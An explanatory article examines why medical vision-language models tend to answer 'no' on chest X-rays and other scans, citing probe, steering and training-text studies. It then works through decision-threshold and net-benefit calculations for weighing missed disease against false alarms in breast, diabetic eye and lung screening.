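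On X-rays with a pneumothorax, Qwen2.5-VL's average margin was −3.91, its most negative for any of the seven findings. At that margin, "No" was typically about 50 times as likely as "Yes" (*e*^3.91 ≈ 50). HuatuoGPT-Vision's margin was −1.10, which makes "No" about three times as likely, and Lingshu's was +1.41. Over all 864 X-rays in the pneumothorax test, Qwen2.5-VL gave its answers an average probability of 97.6% and was right 50% of the time.

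The margin is a score, so it can rank X-rays even when every answer is "no". Qwen2.5-VL's margin had an AUC (AUROC in the paper) of 0.586. With 432 images of each kind, chance could move this figure by about 0.04 in either direction, so the signal is probably real but very weak. If the scores for each kind of image followed bell curves of equal width, the threshold that makes sensitivity and specificity equal would put both at about 56%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

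### Suppressed or weakly represented

To find out whether the network holds more information than its answers show, Kale and Bajwa used a linear probe. This is a separate, very simple classifier that takes the numbers a network computes at one layer, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up. It learns the weights from labelled images. The team trained one on the last layer of each model, just before the answer, and tested it on patients whose X-rays it had not trained on. Its AUC can be compared with that of the margin:

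| Model | Margin, ChestX-ray14 | Probe, ChestX-ray14 | Probe, SIIM-ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.586 | 0.545 | 0.716 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 0.641 | 0.613 | 0.746 |
| Lingshu | 0.841 | 0.786 | 0.851 |
| MedGemma | 0.795 | 0.819 | 0.891 |

Kale and Bajwa conclude that the finding is "represented internally but suppressed at the output", although they also say it is represented more weakly in the failing models than in the others. They suggest that a change at the output might be enough to recover the missed cases.

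The ChestX-ray14 results do not support that hope. If the language model suppressed good evidence, that evidence would be present in the network but absent from the score, so the probe should separate the X-rays better than the margin does. For both failing models, the probe did slightly worse than the margin. The evidence the probe could detect had apparently already reached the yes/no score. The score was poor, and nearly all of its values fell far below the threshold.

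SIIM-ACR gives the suppression account more support, since an AUC of 0.716 is well above chance. But the paper reports no margin AUC for that dataset, so it is impossible to tell how much of the signal was missing from the score. The signal was also weaker than in the working models. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an AUC of 0.716 allows a sensitivity and specificity of about 66% each, while Lingshu's ordinary written answers on those images had a sensitivity of 86.1% and a specificity of 75.0%.

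The probe may succeed partly by detecting chest drains. When the team kept only the ChestX-ray14 pneumothorax cases without a visible drain, its AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.598 for Lingshu and to about 0.42, no better than chance, for the two failing models. Only 92 cases remained, and AI models had judged which ones had a drain. SIIM-ACR could have the same problem, although Kale and Bajwa believe it doesn't because a radiologist outlined the pneumothorax itself. An outlined image can still contain a drain that a probe could learn to recognize. Drains are unlikely to explain all of the probe's success, though, because removing the direction in the network's numbers that best indicated a drain changed the AUC by at most 0.067.

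The team also ran the probe at every layer. In the working models, the signal was strongest in the late layers. In Qwen2.5-VL, it peaked at the first layer, with an AUC of 0.634, and then faded. That pattern fits a signal that is lost before the model answers, but choosing the best layer after seeing the results exaggerates the peak. With the layer chosen inside the cross-validation, the AUC was 0.578, compared with 0.545 at the last layer, a difference that could be due to chance.

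#### Readable is not the same as used

Even a strong probe result would not show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. The probe is trained on labels, so it may pick up information that plays no part in the model's answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, gives the example of information left over from an earlier processing step.

Experiments outside medicine have given mixed results on whether models use the information that a probe can read from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image networks that count objects. A probe could read the count from certain parts of the final layer, but replacing those parts did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, replacing parts from which a probe could read very little did change the answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not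 Causality*, studied a probe for true and false statements in a language model and found that the features most closely aligned with the probe were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's behaviour. By contrast, *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) reports that vision-language models did use the information, because they answered questions about colours and shapes in diagrams less accurately after the researchers overwrote the numbers a probe could read.

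Among medical studies, *MedProb* (Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios, 2026) argues most strongly that models have hidden knowledge. Gemma-4B answered 57.0% of questions about pathology images correctly in words, while a probe on the same model reached 86.4%. The team concludes that the bottleneck is getting the knowledge out of the model.

Their own control weakens this conclusion. They trained new probes with a black image in place of every medical image, so the probes had only the question to learn from. For Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, these probes scored 67.2% and 68.4% on two collections of mostly radiology questions, while the model's own written answers, given with the real images, scored 69.9% and 68.1%. A probe can therefore roughly match the model's accuracy by learning which answers are common for which questions. Using the real images raised the probes' scores by 15 and 8 percentage points, so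 part of their advantage comes from visual information. Kale and Bajwa's probe could not benefit from the question, because they asked the same one about every X-ray and used equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients.

#### Changing the output directly

If the language model suppresses a finding, undoing this should not require retraining. Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026) tried this for pneumonia on 624 chest X-rays of children in *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*. Their method, activation steering, adds a fixed list of numbers (a vector) to one layer while the model runs. They computed a pneumonia vector from the difference between 30 statements that affirm pneumonia and 30 that deny it. As a control, they computed an answer vector from prompts that merely sounded like "yes" or "no".

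MedGemma's score already contained the evidence for pneumonia, and only the threshold was wrong. Choosing a better threshold on separate images, without changing the model, raised F1 from 0.576 to 0.891, and none of the vectors reliably improved on this. The pneumonia vector raised F1 to 0.868, but this doesn't show that it released suppressed knowledge, because the answer vector, which had nothing to do with lungs, raised it to 0.873.

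One of the other two models, NV-Reason-CXR-3B, did seem to benefit. Its F1 rose from 0.769 to 0.862 with the pneumonia vector, even with a threshold chosen separately for each version. But the unsteered model's F1 was no better than that of a program that reports pneumonia in every child. Since 390 of the 624 children were ill, such a program scores 2 × 390 / (2 × 390 + 234), or 0.769. Part of the gain may therefore reflect a badly chosen threshold.

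Nobody has yet published such an experiment on Qwen2.5-VL and pneumothorax. The evidence so far favours a weak representation combined with an extreme threshold over a clear representation that the language model fails to report. Lingshu's results also support this. It started from the same network as Qwen2.5-VL, and after medical training both its probe result and its written answers were much better. *When Do Cheap Probes Predict Expensive Training?* (2026) found a similar link in CT, where probe results from nine image encoder variants predicted how well full language models built on those encoders would perform.

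### Sentences a model can predict without the image

The usual explanation for why these models lean towards "no", which a weak signal does not account for, is the text they train on. Radiologists describe what is normal as well as what is wrong, often in fixed phrases such as "Trachea and both main bronchi are open". A language model learns to predict each next word, with the same cross-entropy penalty that teaches a classifier how common a disease is. After "Trachea and both main bronchi are", the word "open" is almost certain from the text alone. A model that ignores the scan incurs hardly any penalty for such a sentence, so training does little to make it use the scan.

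Bumgardner, Klusty and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation*, when they trained a model to write chest CT reports. They estimate that about 90% of the text in such reports describes normal anatomy. They scored the model by using a program to check each generated report for 18 abnormalities and comparing the results with the correct labels. In the early runs, the F1 score peaked within the first four passes through the training data, then fell to about 0.15 as the model converged on fluent descriptions of a normal chest.

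The team then removed the normal sentences. For each scan, the new training text described only the abnormalities, in random order. Scans without any, about 35–40%, got a single sentence saying that there were no significant abnormalities. F1 no longer collapsed, and its best value rose from 0.304 to 0.427. The team also froze part of the language model after the sixth pass to discourage it from relying on text alone. If the earlier runs lacked this step, it may explain some of the improvement.

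A later stage of the project gives some independent support for this. The finished model had to write complete reports, so the team trained it further on the radiologists' full text, including the sentences that describe normal findings. In four attempts, F1 dropped to between 0.27 and 0.30. It stayed at 0.418 only when the team froze the connections that carry image information into the language model.

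The F1 scores do not show how far the change reduced misses, because false alarms affect them too. The final model had an average sensitivity of 52% and a positive predictive value of 39%, compared with 43% and 49% for the best earlier system, U-VLM. It found more disease, but a larger share of the findings it reported were wrong. When Bumgardner and colleagues replaced the image information with zeros, the model trained on positive findings defaulted to disease, listing abnormalities indiscriminately, which cut its positive predictive value from 41% to 11%. The default evidently depends on the training text, so a developer who removes all normal sentences risks replacing missed findings with invented ones.

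A milder remedy is to keep the normal sentences and give the abnormal ones more weight. Lai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this for chest CT in *Med3D-R1*, multiplying the penalty for mispredicting each word in an abnormal sentence by 1.10. They noticed that reports tend to list normal findings before abnormal ones. They argue that a normal opening makes a language model more likely to keep reporting normal findings, because it predicts each word from the words before it.

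That is a small change, and its size depends on how much of the text is abnormal, on which estimates differ. In the public collection CT-RATE, Lai and colleagues counted 1.22 normal sentences for each abnormal one, while Bumgardner and colleagues put the normal share at 90%. The estimates may differ because a sentence counts as abnormal even if most of its words describe healthy structures. If 45% of the text is abnormal, a weight of 1.10 raises the abnormal text's share of the total weight to 47%. If only 10% is abnormal, the share rises to 11%.

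The weighting made the model's reports more similar to those of radiologists. The largest gain was in CIDEr, a similarity score that gives extra credit for rare phrases, which rose from 20.2 to 23.9. This suggests that the reports described disease more specifically, but the comparison includes no count of missed findings. After this stage of training, the model correctly answered only 27% of multiple-choice questions about which of four abnormalities a scan showed, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers directly, raised this to 42%.

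### Normal sentences in encoder training

Text that describes normal findings can also affect the image encoder. Many encoders learn by contrastive training, in which a network learns to give each image in a batch a high similarity to its own report and a low similarity to the others. To test whether such a network can detect pneumonia, researchers use it to compare an X-ray with sentences such as "There is pneumonia".

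Park, Moon and colleagues point out in *OFF-CLIP* that a report on a diseased patient usually contains normal sentences too. If an X-ray shows pneumonia and its report adds that the heart is normal, training moves the normal sentence closer to a diseased image and further from healthy ones. The trained network may then match a diseased X-ray too closely to normal statements and miss the disease. To address this, *OFF-CLIP* filters normal and uncertain sentences out of abnormal reports.

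In one version of their network, the filter reduced missed findings by 7.1%, from 14% to 13% of all decisions, while false alarms rose from 16% to 17%. In another, it reduced them by 11.8%, from 17% to 15%, while false alarms rose from 13% to 14%. The added false alarms therefore offset most of the benefit. The original network, before any of the team's changes, had almost no misses (0.03% of decisions) and many false alarms (37%), so normal sentences did not make it default to normal, though they may well cause some misses.

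Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*, identify a more basic fault. "No pleural effusion" is true of most X-rays in a batch, but training counts it as correct only for the patient whose report it came from. If 60 of the 128 texts in a batch are true of a given image, a network that uses only the medical findings can at best give each of them a probability of 1/60, for a penalty of log 60, or about 4.1. To lower the penalty further, it has to identify the patient's own text from irrelevant details, such as the wording of the report or a marker in the corner of the X-ray.

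In the team's experiments, the penalty kept falling, but after a while the network became worse at recognizing disease. In a test of whether its response to "cardiomegaly" centred on the heart, its success rate fell from 39% to 21%. The team's correction, which treats every true statement as a match, largely prevented the decline. These results do not measure a bias toward normal or abnormal, but they show how ordinary radiology reports can leave an encoder with a poor representation of disease, which is the more likely fault in Qwen2.5-VL.

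### What models answer without a usable image

If the language model simply expected patients to be healthy, it should also answer "no" when given only the question. Kale and Bajwa's five models did answer "no" to every question about a plain grey square. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues ran a similar test with random noise and a photograph of a cat. Three models that normally used the X-ray, Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B, never answered "yes" for either image. Gemma-4-26B often declined to answer because the photograph of the cat did not show a chest.

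Without an image, language models do not always lean towards "no". MedGemma-27B-text, which takes only text, answered "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about whether a finding was present. Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" to 30.5% without an image, but never when shown noise. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question, with or without an X-ray. Naming a disease in the question may even make a model more likely to answer that the patient has it.

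The "no" seems to come more from a picture without recognizable signs of disease. That answer is reasonable for a grey square or a cat. But if the encoder captures almost nothing of a pneumothorax, the language model receives much the same input as it would for a healthy lung, so it gives the same answer. This would explain why the model can answer "no" so firmly when the encoder represents the disease only weakly. The explanation is a conjecture, because Lotfinia and colleagues did not examine what the encoders captured, and the text-only model was a different network from the MedGemma that read images.

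### When the body itself is unusual

Models can also report what they expect when the image plainly shows something else. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 medical images of rare anatomy and 100 comparable images of typical anatomy, using simple questions such as how many fingers or kidneys were visible. The models averaged 71% accuracy on typical anatomy and 28% on rare anatomy. Three medical students scored 91% on the typical images and 83% on the rare ones, so the unusual features were not especially hard to see.

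Most of the wrong answers described textbook anatomy. When a patient's kidneys had fused into one, the models answered "two" in 96% of cases, and when a hand had extra fingers, they answered "five" in 74%. In the Qwen3-VL family, accuracy on rare anatomy barely changed with size, from 25.0% for the smallest model (2 billion parameters) to 25.9% for the largest (235 billion). Warning the models in the prompt that the anatomy might be atypical usually raised accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points, but most of the gap remained. Nearly all of the models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

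The expectation did not have to favour the typical, however. When Mayer and colleagues wrote a prompt that wrongly suggested unusual anatomy, the models began to fail on the typical images instead. When they asked whether anything in the picture was atypical, the models said yes to most images of both kinds. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, named the right feature in only 34% of the rare cases it flagged. (Some of the "typical" images may have shown other abnormalities.)

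The team also asked three of the models to choose between treatment options. The models tended to pick the more cautious one, which was right for the patients with rare anatomy and wrong for the others. A model may therefore count two healthy kidneys in a patient whose kidneys are fused, yet recommend extra precautions for that patient, without recognizing the fusion in either answer.

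## Weighing a missed disease against a false alarm in screening

Defaulting to "normal" is a fault only if the disease a model misses does more harm than the false alarms that a lower threshold would cause. That depends on how harmful each error is and how common the disease is. People rarely agree on exact values for the harms, but the result of the calculation is often clear without them.

### The probability at which a recall is worthwhile

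Suppose an image gives a patient a probability *p* of disease. Let C_FN be the harm of a miss and C_FP the harm of a false alarm. Recalling the patient for more tests is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so the expected harm of a recall is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Sending the patient home is a mistake only if the patient is ill, and the expected harm is *p* × C_FN. A recall does less harm when *p* × C_FN is larger than (1 − *p*) × C_FP, which means when

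*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a screening programme should recall any woman whose probability of cancer is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. That includes the woman with the faint density, whose probability was 5.7%. Recalling 1,000 women like her would cause 943 false alarms, while recalling none of them would miss 57 cancers, which is as bad as 1,140 false alarms.

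The formula for the threshold comes from two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write it as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Because *B* is a net benefit, the harm of a miss is only what earlier treatment would have gained. If a tumour would be just as curable at the next screen, missing it now does almost no harm. The threshold should therefore be lower when early treatment works better.

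In screening, a flag leads to another test, not straight to treatment. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes two thresholds for the probability of disease when a test is available. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, orders a test between the two, and treats without testing above the higher one. The decision to recall a patient from screening depends on the lower threshold. If the AI's flag only makes a second radiologist look at the image, a false alarm takes a few minutes of that radiologist's time, so the threshold can be lower still.

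The formula can also be used backwards, to work out the relative harms that a threshold implies. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) give the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20%, but not if it were lower. This means he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. They doubt that many men would insist on a 50% risk, because that would mean considering the two equally bad. Yet a vision-language model that writes the more likely of "Yes" and "No" applies that 50% threshold to everyone.

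### Net benefit and a choice between two models

Vickers and a colleague, Elena Elkin, turned this idea into a score for comparing models in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). For *n* patients and a threshold probability *t*,

net benefit = true positives/*n* − (false positives/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The last factor converts false alarms into an equivalent number of detected cases. At a threshold of 1/21 it is 1/20, so 20 false alarms cancel out one detected case. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare it to an exchange rate between currencies. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding 7 ill people in every 100 patients with no false alarms. A model also has to beat recalling everybody and recalling nobody (which has a net benefit of zero).

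Take two models with very different leans. Model A has a sensitivity of 67.4% and a specificity of 99.6%, and model B has 92.6% and 79.2%. These are the rates that Nouyed and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2 and MedGemma-1.5 on retinal photographs, borrowed here purely for illustration. The table applies them to 10,000 people, with net benefit also counted in cases per 10,000 and a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm:

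| Prevalence | Strategy | Cases found | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | Model A | 40 | 40 | 38 |
| 0.6% | Model B | 56 | 2,068 | −48 |
| 0.6% | Recall everybody | 60 | 9,940 | −437 |
| 30% | Model A | 2,022 | 28 | 2,021 |
| 30% | Model B | 2,778 | 1,456 | 2,705 |
| 30% | Recall everybody | 3,000 | 7,000 | 2,650 |

At a prevalence of 0.6%, which is typical of breast screening, model B finds about 15 more cases than model A and raises about 2,030 more false alarms, or 134 per extra case. At 30%, as in a clinic for patients with symptoms, it finds 756 more cases and raises 1,428 more false alarms, or 1.9 per extra case. The difference in prevalence alone makes the model that defaults to normal the better choice for screening and the worse one for the clinic.

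The price of an extra case follows from a short formula:

extra false alarms per extra case = (difference in false-alarm rate / difference in sensitivity) × healthy people per ill person

For these two models, the first factor is 0.204/0.252, or 0.81. The second is 166 at a prevalence of 0.6% and 2.3 at 30%, so nearly all of the change comes from prevalence.

The comparison should use the extra false alarms that model B raises over model A. At the lower prevalence, model B raises 37 false alarms for each case it finds, which may sound tolerable, but model A would have found most of those cases with about one false alarm each.

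We can choose between these models without knowing the exact exchange rate. At 0.6%, model A is the best of the four strategies for any rate from 2 to 130 false alarms per miss. At 30%, model B is best for rates between 1.9 and 25, and recalling everybody is better above 25. A decision curve shows this by plotting each strategy's net benefit over a range of thresholds. Vickers and colleagues recommend the strategy that does best over the whole range of thresholds that reasonable doctors and patients might choose.

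The figure of 134 is less certain than it looks. With the same two models' rates on the second collection of photographs, DeepDRiD, there would be 49 false alarms for each extra case at 0.6%. A hospital should use its own measured rates in the formula.

### What the two errors cost in breast screening

According to the NHS leaflet for women invited to breast screening in England, 4 in every 100 women need further tests and 1 of the 4 has cancer. That makes three false alarms for each cancer found. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) reports 19,291 cancers found in 2.15 million women in 2024/25, or 9.0 per 1,000. If model B alone decided which women to recall, it would recall about 21% of them, or some 460,000 a year instead of about 86,000. Assessment clinics could not handle that many, and the women with cancer would wait in the same queue as the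 rest.

False alarms add up over a lifetime of screening. In *Five-Year Absolute Risk–Based and Age-Based Breast Cancer Screening in the US*, Alagoz, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated screening every two years from age 40 to 74. For every 1,000 women, they estimate 1,365 false-positive recalls, 200 benign biopsies and 6.8 breast cancer deaths prevented (5.5 in one of their two models and 8.2 in the other). That is about 200 false alarms and 29 benign biopsies for each death prevented. The simulation assumes that every woman attends every screen, so real programmes would cause less harm and prevent fewer deaths.

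#### Putting anxiety and survival on one scale

Health economists compare the distress of a false alarm with a death by measuring both in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in perfect health, or a longer period in worse health. *Quality‐adjusted life years in the presence and absence of organized mammographic screening* (Groeneweg, van Ravesteyn and colleagues, 2025) models 100,000 Norwegian women from age 50 to 85, with and without an invitation to screening every two years until 69. It assumes that a false alarm lowers a woman's quality of life by 0.025 for a month and by 0.0125 for another three years. That comes to a loss of about 0.04 QALYs, or two weeks of perfect health.

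The screening programme gained 6,819 quality-adjusted life years in a scenario that took the reduction in deaths from a simulation. It gained 7,444 in an optimistic scenario and 2,446 in a pessimistic one, which assumed that screening cut breast cancer deaths by at most 20% and that half of the cancers it found were harmless.

These figures give a rough estimate of how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one cancer. With 75% attendance, ten rounds and 6 cancers per 1,000 screens, the programme would find about 4,500 cancers and cause about 14,700 false alarms, which together would lose about 580 QALYs. Adding those QALYs back to the net gain and dividing by 4,500 gives 0.7 to 1.8 QALYs per cancer found. Finding one cancer is therefore worth about 17 to 45 false alarms, which corresponds to a recall threshold between 2% and 6%.

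On those terms, finding one extra cancer does not justify 134 false alarms. But this result depends heavily on counting three years of worry after a false alarm. If the distress lasted only the first month, each false alarm would mean a loss of 0.002 QALYs, and finding one cancer would justify between 320 and 860 false alarms. Model B would then be the better model for breast screening, if the clinics had the capacity. How long women stay worried after a false alarm matters more to this choice than any plausible error in the models' measured sensitivity.

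The estimate leaves out money and staff time, and including them would lower the exchange rate. The estimate also assigns every cancer the same average value. Finding a faint cancer may be worth more than average because it is early, or less because it may grow slowly or the next screen would still find it in time.

#### The evidence that early detection saves lives

The argument against tolerating missed cases rests on evidence that screening reduces deaths. *Breast cancer incidence, by stage at diagnosis, and mortality*, a study of 21 European countries, cites a review of 43 cohort studies in which breast cancer deaths were 22% lower among women invited to screening and 33% lower among those who attended. The 33% figure is probably somewhat too high, because women who attend may be healthier in other ways. Trials from more than 30 years ago found a reduction of about 20% among invited women.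 In the 21 countries, the number of women diagnosed with stage IV cancer, which has spread to other organs, also fell considerably, particularly after screening began.

Finding cancer early can spare women harsher treatment as well as improve survival. Groeneweg and colleagues point out that women whose cancer causes symptoms before diagnosis get more aggressive treatment than women whose cancer is found by screening. A woman whose cancer is missed may therefore need chemotherapy she could have avoided, even if the cancer is still curable two years later.

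### Diabetic eye screening and lung screening

*Economic evaluation for medical artificial intelligence* reports that, in diabetic eye screening, patients who need a specialist but don't see one have a 4.5 times higher yearly risk of going blind than treated patients. A false alarm usually means a visit to an eye clinic and no biopsy. This difference in harm suggests that the best threshold is low, and the study's results support this.

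The study simulated 30 years of annual screening for 251,535 people with diabetes in China, using the same AI model at 1,100 operating points. The most accurate operating point had a sensitivity of 93.3% and a specificity of 87.7%. The best value came from a more sensitive one, with a sensitivity of 96.3% and a specificity of 80.4%. It cost an extra 14.8 million US dollars and gained 839 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). That is about $17,700 per QALY, below the limit of $30,828, which is three times China's GDP per person.

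The number of extra false referrals that the best-value setting accepts for each extra case depends on prevalence:

| Prevalence of disease needing referral | Best-value sensitivity and specificity | Extra false referrals | Extra cases found | False referrals per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 95.8% and 82.4% | 12,756 | 250 | 51 |
| 8% | 96.3% and 80.4% | 16,909 | 604 | 28 |
| 12% | 96.6% and 79.2% | 18,900 | 1,028 | 18 |

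The "best" setting was only slightly better than its closest alternatives, however. At the programme's actual prevalence of 7.4%, the last increase in sensitivity, from 95.8% to 96.3%, cost about $29,000 per QALY gained, just under the limit. Three settings with sensitivities between 95.4% and 96.3% were each worth about $11 million more than the most accurate one, so a programme has some freedom to choose among them for other reasons, such as how many patients its clinics can see.

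The same study contains an argument for missing more disease. The cheapest of the worthwhile settings caught 88.2% of cases, saved $5.5 million and lost 1,490 QALYs, or about $3,700 saved per QALY lost. A poor health system that can buy a QALY for less than that, for instance with blood-pressure drugs, would do more good by accepting the misses and spending the savings there. The argument holds only if the savings are spent on health care.

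In lung screening with CT, the harm of a false alarm varies too much to be given a single value. Most suspicious nodules lead only to another scan some months later, but a few lead to a needle biopsy through the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. A programme can tolerate many unnecessary repeat scans but few unnecessary biopsies, so it makes sense to set the threshold for a repeat scan much lower than the threshold for a biopsy. A missed lung cancer is also likely to do more harm than a breast cancer missed for the same length of time, because lung cancer tends to progress faster.

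### When a miss does little harm, or even some good

A true positive can harm the patient through overdiagnosis, which means finding a real disease that would never have caused trouble. The patient then undergoes unnecessary treatment, which the NHS leaflet calls the main risk of breast screening. A confusion matrix counts such a case as a success, so a model's higher sensitivity may come partly from detecting cancers that did not need to be found.

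Estimates of overdiagnosis in the review *Mammographic screening* range from 0 to 54%, and from 11% to 22% in randomized trials. The review also gives a figure of about one in seven cancers found by screening every two years between ages 50 and 74. The length of follow-up explains part of the spread, because some cancers that look harmless after two years would have caused symptoms after ten. *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis* models this for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. The estimated overdiagnosed share of DCIS found by screening was 27.0% after 2 years of follow-up and 19.6% after 25. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening, treats the share as unknown in its *Final Recommendation Statement*.

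The Norwegian figures show how much overdiagnosis affects the exchange rate. Across the treatments that Groeneweg and colleagues assume, an overdiagnosed woman loses an average of 0.47 QALYs in ten years, the same loss as from 12 false alarms. If one in five of the extra cancers that a more sensitive model finds is harmless, the loss from overdiagnosis averages about 0.09 QALYs per extra cancer found, equivalent to two or three false alarms. If half are harmless, the loss is equivalent to about six. In these calculations, the harm from overdiagnosis is smaller than the benefit of finding the other cancers.

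There is little reason to expect that a model that defaults to normal would help against overdiagnosis by missing mainly harmless cancers. It misses what is hard to see, and a faint tumour can be aggressive. Even examining the cells is a poor way to tell harmless cancers from dangerous ones. In the same model of DCIS, 23.6% of grade 1 cases and 17.5% of grade 3 cases were overdiagnosed after 25 years of follow-up. A program that ignored every grade 1 case would spare about one in four of these women unnecessary treatment, but leave the rest with untreated disease that would later cause problems.

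Retinopathy provides a better example of harmless misses. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* tested the program DAIRET on 1,051 patients. It caught only 59.5% of all retinopathy but found all 25 patients whose disease was advanced enough for referral. The roughly 75 patients it missed all had mild disease, which doctors usually just check again at the next visit. With only 25 referable cases, the true sensitivity for referable disease could be as low as 86%, and no patient had severe disease. Still, the harm of a miss here depends almost entirely on the grade of disease, which a single overall sensitivity doesn't show. A programme should therefore decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid one missed case separately for each grade that leads to different care.

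#### Staff time

Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although nearly all are normal. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations in which AI triage could have cut the radiologists' reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. For 10,000 women at Norway's usual cancer rate, that would save about 14,000 readings and miss one or two cancers.

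If a shortage of radiologists keeps other women from being screened, those 14,000 readings could cover double-reading for another 7,000 women, about 42 of whom would have cancer. Accepting the misses would then save lives overall. In England, though, low attendance also limits screening, since about three in ten invited women did not attend. The 2.7% also excludes interval cancers.

### The argument that the next round will catch it

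People who defend a high threshold often point out that screening is repeated. If a model catches a share *s* of cases in each round, independently of the other rounds, it misses a share (1 − *s*)^*n* in all *n* rounds. Model A, with a sensitivity of 67.4%, would miss 33% of cases after one round, 11% after two and 3.5% after three.

Independence is a poor assumption for an image classifier. It gives the same image the same score every time, and a density that looks the same two years later will get a similar score. Suppose, for example, that 60% of cases are obvious and model A catches 95% of them in each round, while 40% are faint and it catches 26%. Its overall sensitivity is still 67.4%, but the misses pile up differently:

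| Rounds | Missed if all cases are alike | Missed if 40% are faint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.6% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 16.2% |

By the third round, practically every remaining miss is a faint case. If the model rejected the faint sign every time, the share of cases missed would stay at or above 40% until the disease grew. By the time the model found it, much of the benefit of screening may have gone.

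Screening can also miss a disease repeatedly as it gets worse. With the two-answer prompts, GPT-4o detected severe retinopathy far more often than mild. But if every eye got worse by one grade between rounds, from mild to moderate to severe, and the model's answers were otherwise independent, it would still miss 22% of eyes in all three rounds. Qwen2.5-VL missed even the largest pneumothoraces, so waiting for the disease to grow would not help that model detect it.

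The argument is stronger when it concerns an occasional miss of a slow disease. USPSTF's *Breast Cancer* guideline summary cites American data in which women screened every two years had no more cancers of stage IIB or higher than women screened every year. A delay of one year therefore seems to do little harm on average. But after a missed cancer, the next screening is two years away in a two-yearly programme and three years away in England. The NHS sends no further invitations to a woman screened shortly before she turns 71.

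There is also some evidence that even one extra year between screenings matters. Healio (2024) reports modelling in which yearly screening prevented more breast cancer deaths than screening every two years. With three-dimensional mammography, yearly screening also raised false-positive recalls from 1,376 to 2,096 per 1,000 women, and overdiagnosed cancers from 14 to 19. The Task Force weighed this trade-off and recommended screening every two years, a respectable precedent for accepting some later diagnoses in exchange for fewer false alarms rather than seeking the highest possible sensitivity.

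If we count the chances of detection over several rounds, we also have to count the false alarms. If false alarms were independent between rounds, ten rounds with model B's specificity of 79.2% would give 90% of healthy women at least one, compared with 4% for model A. The true figure for model B would be lower, because the same harmless spot would often cause a false alarm in every round. But some healthy women who are recalled repeatedly may well leave the programme.

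### Who should set the exchange rate

Any method of picking the threshold implies an exchange rate between misses and false alarms, even if nobody chose one. Picking the threshold with the highest accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Maximising the Youden index or balanced accuracy treats a miss as being as bad as (1 − prevalence)/prevalence false alarms. In the Swiss programme that Blum and colleagues studied, their use of the Youden index implied that one missed cancer was as bad as 173 false alarms. That figure came from the prevalence and not from anything known about the women, though Blum and colleagues might have defended it if asked.

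Official minimum standards are not much better founded. *Economic evaluation for medical artificial intelligence* reports that the recommended minimums for eye screening in Britain and Australia were 95% for specificity but only 80% or 60% for sensitivity. The US Food and Drug Administration set 85.0% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity when it authorized the first AI system, so a model could easily meet the recommendations and fail the FDA's standard, or the reverse. These standards rested mostly on experience with particular cameras and methods, without explicit evidence on cost-effectiveness.

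A simple way to get a rate is to ask doctors. According to *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, one is fairly easy to derive from common medical practice. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer has a threshold of 10%, and so counts a miss as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. But practice varies. Breast screening recalls about 3% of women in Norway and 4% in England. In Canada, *Cost-Effectiveness of Breast Cancer Screening Using Digital Mammography in Canada* uses 9% as its baseline, against a national target of 5% for women screened before. Some of this variation reflects differences in age and equipment, but doctors in these countries would probably also disagree about whether to recall the same woman.

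Patients' preferences differ even more. Vickers and colleagues describe a man with young children who wants to find any lethal cancer while it is curable, and a doctor who doubts the value of early detection in older patients. Djulbegovic and colleagues include such preferences in the threshold by multiplying the harm of treatment by the weight the patient gives it. Someone who dreads treatment twice as much as the average patient has a threshold twice as high.

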